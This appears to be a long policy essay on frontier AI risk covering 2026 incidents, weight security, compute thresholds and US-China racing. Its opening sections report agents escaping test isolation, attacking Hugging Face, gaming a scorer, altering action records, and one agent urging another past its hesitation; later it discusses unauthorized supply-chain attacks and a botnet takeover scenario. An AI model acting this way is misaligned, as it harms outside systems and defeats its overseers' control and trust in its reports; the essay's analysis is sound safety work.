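In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

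They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that at Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data. Amodei treats the incident as a serious warning but accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

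Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce ExploitGym's answers without solving the problems, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look honest. Some also altered the records of their actions. Their efforts gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

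Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI only found out that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

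OpenAI concluded that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The agents had also learned to communicate without permission, and they adopted one another's goals. The company has since isolated its test systems more strictly, tightened access to model weights and spent more on monitoring what models write as they reason.

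OpenAI commissioned the outside investigation and limited it to 7–13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators say that they spent six days at the company and that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. Outsiders have therefore examined the height of the attack fairly closely, but the public depends mostly on OpenAI's account of the two months before it, when better monitoring might have prevented it.

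The research model that led the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. A size limit that allowed one would probably have allowed the other.

### Incidents at other companies

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, lost control of security evaluations, and that their models reached real systems over the summer. Most of these cases took little skill.

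Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems. Its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude therefore had some reason to think that its targets were imaginary. Anthropic adds that each case involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to the exercise and hid nothing, and that in some cases the model tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it.

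These cases were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the search had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. A seven-month delay leaves a developer little chance of stopping a break-in while it is happening. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

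On 9 October Anthropic reported milder cases from its evaluations and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Outsiders cannot easily check this judgement because Anthropic did not name the organisations. Submitting a form takes no hacking skill, so even a weak model can do harm this way if it has internet access and poor judgement about when to stop.

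Newer models have not clearly become better behaved. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked it for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a program that other people will install, in simulated security tests. The model carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects. It took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI had turned off the filters that should block such actions, so the figure measures what the model attempts, and fewer attempts would succeed in the public version.

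### From one company to the whole internet

Amodei worries about a swarm that is more capable than the one in July but no better behaved. In September 2026, he suggested that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not predict that the attack would happen.

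The claim assumes that capability keeps rising fast, and so far it has. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle would grow about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in twelve. But the trend isn't enough to predict the date, because nobody knows how long a task "taking over the internet" would be on that scale, or whether a single number can describe it.

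The swarm would also have to misbehave in the same way, escape again and stay unnoticed for long enough. AISI's simulations suggest that bad behaviour persists without safeguards. Escape should be harder now that OpenAI has changed its systems, but a developer that hasn't made such changes could repeat its mistakes. The main attack began on 8 July, and the agents had about twelve days before OpenAI connected them to it. The same agents can do much less if a company notices within an hour.

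The word "persistent" also assumes that a swarm could outlast a shutdown. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. To survive that, a swarm would have to leave behind malicious software that works without the model, or copy the model to other machines. Most hijacked computers could not run a frontier model, because it needs many specialized chips. A swarm that took over data centres might find enough chips, but the owners would probably notice.

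Finally, Amodei's scenario requires the internet's defences to stay about as weak as they are now. The internet runs on many kinds of software, and a flaw in one kind does not expose the rest. The scenario is possible, but it needs several failures at once, and 6 to 12 months is a guess. Much less would have to go wrong to cause a smaller disaster. If the July agents had attacked a hospital's servers in search of something useful to them, the harm could have been serious even at their level of skill.

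### Holding back a release

A developer can respond to these risks by letting defenders use a model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra to the public, with filters meant to block attacks.

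The head start lasts only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model in its tests, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a Claude model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on cyber ranges. Price offers little protection either, since a long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with those Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model.

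If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model in the first half of 2027 that is as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. But AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jump that came with Mythos Preview. In July 2026 the British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as an open model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models.

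### Stolen weights

If a developer cannot protect its model's weights, someone could steal them and use the model without having to train it, and the developer could suddenly lose its head start. It therefore makes little sense to train a dangerous model before its weights can be protected.

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, but the finished model is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file that fits on a single hard drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the computers that store the model to ten megabits per second, copying it would take more than 18 days, which leaves much more time to notice the theft. A thief who carries a copy out of the building on a drive avoids that limit, so developers have to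 guard against their own staff as well as outside hackers.

In 2024, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
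| 3 | Organized criminals and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

At the time, RAND's researchers thought that no company could reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies.

Companies publish too little for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale with confidence. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, mainly because someone might use a stolen model to make weapons. The new standard was meant to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not states that targeted Anthropic specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. That is somewhere near RAND's third level. OpenAI tightened access to its weights in August 2026 but did not say which attackers it could now keep out.

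The July incident is a bad sign, even though OpenAI reported no theft of weights. Its agents became administrators of a research cluster and kept attacking the company's systems for days before an alert led anyone to notice. Starting inside the company gave them an advantage, but a disloyal employee has the same advantage, and a company at the third level should be able to stop one.

Each level of RAND's scale is also based on a certain kind of attacker, and AI is changing what those attackers can do. A gang that can buy a skilled break-in for the price of a few hours' computing may soon be as dangerous as a state agency was in 2024. A company could then maintain all its defences and still become less secure every year. This is perhaps the best reason to delay building more capable models until security improves.

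Theft is different from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. A rival might ask a chatbot millions of programming questions and train on the replies, while the original weights never leave the developer's computers. The rival learns only what the answers reveal, still has to pay for training, and usually gets a weaker model. Developers try to prevent distillation by spotting accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but this doesn't protect the weights from theft. Keeping a model for internal use prevents distillation by outsiders, but the weights can still be stolen. Both methods can shorten a country's lead, but if a competitor catches up by distillation, that isn't evidence that the developer guarded its weights badly.

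### Do attackers or defenders gain first?

The main counterargument to these concerns is that a model that can find security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. The UK government is already testing frontier models in its cyber defence.

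The figures so far support this reply. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts have not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, but that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects an unprecedented rise in incidents soon. A few months of data are not enough to tell whether defenders are winning or attackers have not caught up yet.

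Defenders have advantages before a flaw becomes public. A software maker has the source code, knows how the program should behave and may get the newest model months before criminals do. If the maker finds the flaw first, it can write a fix before anyone attacks.

A software flaw remains dangerous after its patch is published, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The hospitals and companies affected had not installed it or were using versions of Windows too old to receive it.

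Finding more flaws can therefore make a slow organisation less safe for a time. If repairs arrive at a steady rate, the average number of publicly known flaws that an organisation still has open is

$$\text{open flaws} = \text{repairs published per month} \times \text{months taken to install one}.$$

A hospital that needs 100 security patches a month and takes a month to install each one has about 100 known holes at any time. If AI raises the number of patches to 1,000 a month, the hospital will have about 1,000 known holes at any time. To keep the number at 100, it would have to install each patch within about three days. Some patches matter much more than others, so the count overstates the danger. But an attacker may need only one hole, and a company that has patched 99% of its 1,000 computers still has ten that are vulnerable.

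Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. Chismon cites a maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. A criminal can let an agent try anything, because the victim suffers the harm if it crashes the victim's computers. A hospital that lets an agent install software fixes overnight has to be sure that the scanners will work in the morning, and somebody has to take responsibility if they don't.

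*NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, from KBY Technologies, reports that after the Zero Energy result the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. Phones and web browsers already update themselves, so their users should benefit early. Updating factory machines and medical devices may take months because someone has to test each change, and some no longer receive updates at all.

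Cheaper attacks will probably also change who gets attacked. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to help hostile groups work faster and on a larger scale, but not to change what they want. Small organisations have often escaped skilled attackers because they were not worth the trouble. A criminal who must pay a skilled team $20,000 for each break-in will ignore a dental practice that might pay a $5,000 ransom. If the break-in costs $50, the practice becomes a worthwhile target, and it probably has nobody on its staff who installs security fixes within hours.

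## Is size the right thing to restrain?

A limit on size would give personal data some protection, but it would do little about hacking, unintended actions or theft. Those risks depend more on what a model can do and what it can access. Most laws that single out large models do so by training compute, not parameter count. Training compute helps a regulator choose which models to examine, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is safe.

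### Which quantity each risk follows

In the table, "yes" means experiments or incidents show the risk rising with the quantity, and "no" means the evidence gives no sign of this. "Indirect" means the quantity matters only because it tends to raise something else, such as capability. "Likely" means the link is plausible but nobody seems to have measured it.

| Risk | Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Capability | Breadth of release |
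|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of personal data | Yes, if the data stay the same | Yes for repeated text, no for other text | Indirect | Likely, for inferred facts | Likely |
| Data poisoning | Yes, in most tests | No | Indirect | Likely | Likely |
| Misuse | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Yes, in tests | Likely |
| Unintended actions | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Mixed | No |
| Theft of weights | No | No | Likely | Likely | Unclear |

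No single quantity covers every risk. The number of parameters affects what a model absorbs from its data, and capability affects what someone can do with the model. Training compute isn't directly linked to any of the first four risks, but it probably affects the risk of theft, because a thief saves more by stealing a model that cost more to train.

A cap on compute could even fail to reduce leakage. Under a cap of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion parameters on one trillion tokens. The larger model would have 100 times as many parameters per token and would probably memorize far more. The cap would allow it, though few developers would choose it because it would be a poor use of the money.

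Unintended actions fit the table worst. GPT-6 Astra took more unauthorized actions than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of the incidents at Anthropic required no skill, only an internet connection. Limits on access would probably prevent more of these incidents than a limit on any quantity in the table.

### How laws count compute

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token comes from two steps. When the model guesses the next token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text,

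$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It is well below the threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

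Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, but its weights file would be just as large.

The European threshold allows exceptions in both directions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the developer of a model above it may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and that the European Commission may classify a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of users.

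Compute thresholds have been politically unstable. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since revoked it (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's (Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April it had still not committed to a change, and tens of models were about to pass the current threshold of 10²⁵ (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

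### Why regulators chose it

Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so a law can require them to put security in place before there are any weights to steal. They can test a model's hacking ability only once the model exists.

Compute is also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stresses that large collections of chips are detectable and that few companies supply the chips. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. The parameter count is easier to manipulate because a developer can remove many parameters from a finished model with little loss of ability.

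Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶. Few universities or start-ups would spend that much on one model.

This advantage shrinks as chips improve. At the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, a doubling of computation per dollar about every two years, the $7 million run would now cost about $3 million. This supports David Sacks's claim that a proposed American cutoff of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. The leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The size of the burden depends on what the law requires above the cutoff, since a short notification costs much less than an outside audit.

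Heim and Koessler treat compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the four. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, then testing the models it catches. They also say that privacy rules should apply to every general-purpose model, because privacy risks arise however much compute the developer used. By their reasoning, then, a compute threshold is the wrong tool for the privacy concern that El-Mhamdi and colleagues started from.

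### Capability without a larger training run

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler replied the same year that her argument overlooked the purpose of thresholds. They expected the link between compute and capability to weaken only gradually, and thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

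Since then, developers have found more ways to raise capability without a larger main training run. One is to use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10²⁴ if it can work on each answer for longer.

Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this extra work. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of performance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it, and suggests adding a second, lower threshold instead. I find the objection convincing, because a developer can't know before training how much extra work its customers will have the model do. The benefit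 of extra work is also limited. A GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, adds capability after the main training run. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count the compute used in such later training, partly because it was usually only about 1% of the main run's. That advice is less sound now that more of the improvement comes from later training. California's law counts this compute, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act says the total should include it.

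Distillation can also keep a capable model below a threshold. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of examples. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on those examples takes another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is about a fifth of the EU threshold, even if the regulator counts the compute used to generate the examples, as the preamble suggests. Training the large model may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that isn't counted in the small model's total. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may do so at the tasks in the examples.

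Recent figures from Anthropic support Hooker's view. According to company statements quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even counting reinforcement learning. Many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the discussion, thinks the largest models, such as Mythos, may well have used more. Even so, some models at the frontier seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

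A low threshold can still serve as a first filter, which is how Ansari would use it. But the Anthropic figures make it hard to argue that a model below 10²⁶ is safe to ignore.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

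Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium at first, until competition removes it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that earlier estimates ranged from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

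These figures are prices for using a model, so they also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability may fall more slowly. If it falls by a factor *a* each year, a capability that now takes *C* FLOP will slip below a threshold *T* after

$$t = \frac{\log(C/T)}{\log a}\ \text{years}.$$

The table applies this to a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rates are assumptions, and the last one shows what would happen if training models became cheaper as fast as using them has.

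| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the capability slips below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 13-fold | 11 months |

Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. At fivefold a year, a developer that used 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 2026, close to the figure Sacks gives for today's leading models. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year over the same period, matching that developer's 2023 model would now take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

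So the EU's threshold has become too low for a regulator that wants to watch only the leading companies, and too high for one that wants to catch every model as capable as the leaders of 2023. No single number would suit both, but raising the threshold would at least keep the regulator's work manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed the current threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶.

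Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest model. This would keep the rule aimed at the leaders. But under the same assumptions, each year the exempt models could use five times as much compute and get three times as much out of each operation. A model that would have counted as dangerous one year could be exempt the next, with no evidence that the world was better prepared for it.

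Measuring capability directly avoids this problem but creates others. Testers can show that a model can break into a network, but they can hardly prove that it can't, because a better prompt might bring out the ability. A company could also choose easy tests, and a model might deliberately do badly.

Pachocki has proposed using the loss after the main training run as one basis for common limits. Loss is harder to game than a test score, and it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they hack.

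### Smaller models for particular jobs

Companies could also avoid some of the risks by using small models built for one purpose and trained on text that someone has checked. At 20 tokens per parameter, 20 billion tokens of checked text would be enough to train a model with a billion parameters. This would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/80,000 of the EU threshold.

Specialized models are better for some jobs. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Heim and Koessler report that biological tools like this generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that their performance depends much more on good data.

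Small general models have also improved, which weakens the case for a size limit. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several broad tests. If the same gap held for hacking, a model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos Preview would run on a home computer by the spring of 2027. That is far from certain, because broad tests are a poor measure of a model's ability to carry out long attacks on a network. Small models may also be trained on data that nobody has checked.

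A year's delay can matter a lot for difficult work, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy shows. Small models also can store fewer rare facts. A company can partly make up for this by letting the model consult a database, and can then delete a record without retraining the model. But looking up a rare disease is easier than reasoning well about a patient who has it.

Vetted data and a narrow purpose reduce different risks. A model trained without private text has none to repeat, and relying on a few trusted sources gives attackers fewer chances to poison the training data. A model that can only sort invoices won't write attack code, and thieves have less reason to steal it. If it also can't run commands, it won't break into servers.

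Many useful models can't avoid private data, though. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters has to use letters about patients, and Szep and colleagues found that even a small model can then leak names. A model with a narrow purpose may also be dangerous. The revoked US order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, because even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone make a weapon.

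Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker make a broader case for smaller models in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. As *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarizes it, scale alone does not explain improvements in performance, and many valuable applications don't need it. Pursuing scale also raises costs, harms the environment, distorts research and concentrates power in a few companies. The framework draws on their work to recommend that researchers compare large models with simpler ones and report their compute and energy use, and that reviewers not demand experiments more expensive than those already done.

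This is mostly an argument about waste and power. It doesn't show that small models are secure, and it doesn't require anyone to stop building large ones. But it would help with security in one way, because a hospital or bank that compared a small model with a large one might find that it didn't need to send its records to a frontier model.

Cheaper models may also lead people to use AI much more, a rebound effect that *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) warns about. If a task costs one-thirteenth as much and a company therefore runs it twenty times as often, the company's bill rises by about half, and the model has twenty times as many chances to reveal a name or follow a planted instruction.

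## Would slowing down hand the lead to China or to less careful developers?

If careful developers slow down and nobody else does, someone less careful may build the most capable models first. The slowdown would then change who takes the risk without reducing it. This is the most common objection to slowing down, and it is much stronger against a long slowdown than a short one. American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones, probably enough to give up about a year of progress without falling behind. A slowdown of many years, which some researchers want, would need China's agreement.

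### When restraint makes things worse

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company has an 80% chance of being the first to build some dangerous model, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. A careless rival has the other 20%, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it is first. The total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. If the careful company slows down, it might cut that 5% to 1%, but raise the rival's chance of being first to 60%. The total risk would then rise to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20%, or 12.4%. With these numbers, slowing down lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of being first stays below about 37%.

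The objection assumes that somebody will take the risk anyway, which is often false for personal data. If a hospital decides not to train a model on its patients' letters, no Chinese company can train on them instead. But anyone can copy the public web, so the objection does count against strict privacy rules for that data. Google's researchers estimate that privacy-preserving training is about five years behind ordinary training, and no developer is five years ahead of its competitors.

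In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument often heard in this debate: America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said much the same, warning that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Johnson did want independent auditors and more transparency, and thought companies could slow down on their own: "If they want to slow it down, they should."

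Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away from the US on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). But later that month he told companies that the government could not absolve them of responsibility for what they build (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, 2026). When asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump answered that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026).

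### A race between two developers

Johnson overlooks a prisoner's dilemma in advising that companies can simply slow down if they want to. Each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be "fast" or "secure". If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time. Each developer that chooses "fast" also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each would lose 200. The table shows each developer's average payoff.

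| | B is secure | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is secure** | A 50, B 50 | A −10, B 70 |
| **A is fast** | A 70, B −10 | A 10, B 10 |

If B is secure, A gets 50 by being secure and 70 by being fast. If B is fast, A loses 10 by being secure and gains 10 by being fast. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 10 each, when they could have had 50 each by both being secure. This outcome is stable because a developer that slows down alone makes itself worse off.

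The race stops being stable if a disaster looks bad enough. Going fast raises A's expected winnings by 40 but adds an expected loss equal to a tenth of the damage from a disaster. A therefore benefits from racing only if it puts that damage below 400. If both developers put it at 500, both will choose to be secure, without a treaty or inspectors. A larger prize makes racing more attractive, so someone who believes, as Bessent does, that nothing else would matter if China won will accept a great deal of risk to prevent that.

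Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but the prize for winning the race may not be. He doubts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would let China disable America's nuclear forces, and says nuclear security experts find the idea hard to accept. If they are right, coming second would be bad for America but not fatal, and the case for racing is much weaker.

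Inspections can also change the outcome. Suppose A and B each promise to be secure, and to go fast only after catching the other cheating. If A cheats and B finds out in time, they both race and A gets 10. If B doesn't find out, A gets 70. When B catches cheats with probability *q*, cheating is worth

$$10q + 70(1-q).$$

When *q* is above one third, this is less than the 50 that A gets by keeping its promise. Inspectors can therefore miss a lot of cheating and still make honesty the better choice. But they don't remove the other stable outcome, in which both developers race, because a developer that expects its rival to race regardless will still do better by racing.

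*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams that can give up safety for speed. In the model, the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that knows it is barely behind can see that a small cut in safety might win the race. This suggests that inspectors should report whether a developer is following the security rules but, where possible, not disclose how capable its newest model is.

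The US government could end the dilemma among American companies by making them all follow the same rule. Some have slowed down a little without one. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Altman says OpenAI slowed down "at a real competitive cost". But no government can impose a rule on both American and Chinese companies. As a result, according to University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears falling further behind.

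### How large is the American lead?

The US leads China by a wide margin in compute but by only a few months in model quality. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the compute ratio at about nine to one. Other estimates are lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares each country's total compute capacity. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates each country's share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and projects that the shares will stay about the same through 2027. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecast the number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025.

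| Source | What it compares | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack | AI compute | no separate figure | no separate figure | about 9 |
| RAND | Share of compute capacity | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| AI Futures Project | Share of advanced chips | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 |

The lowest ratio comes from counting chips, and CSIS says the gap in compute is larger than the gap in chips. Spending figures also suggest a US lead. According to the research institute Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

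The models are much closer. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Averages like this can hide large differences on hard tasks. Qi also quotes JPMorgan's view that Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier, but the British and American government tests showed that its hacking ability did not. AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking is probably a better guide for security, though not every open model is Chinese.

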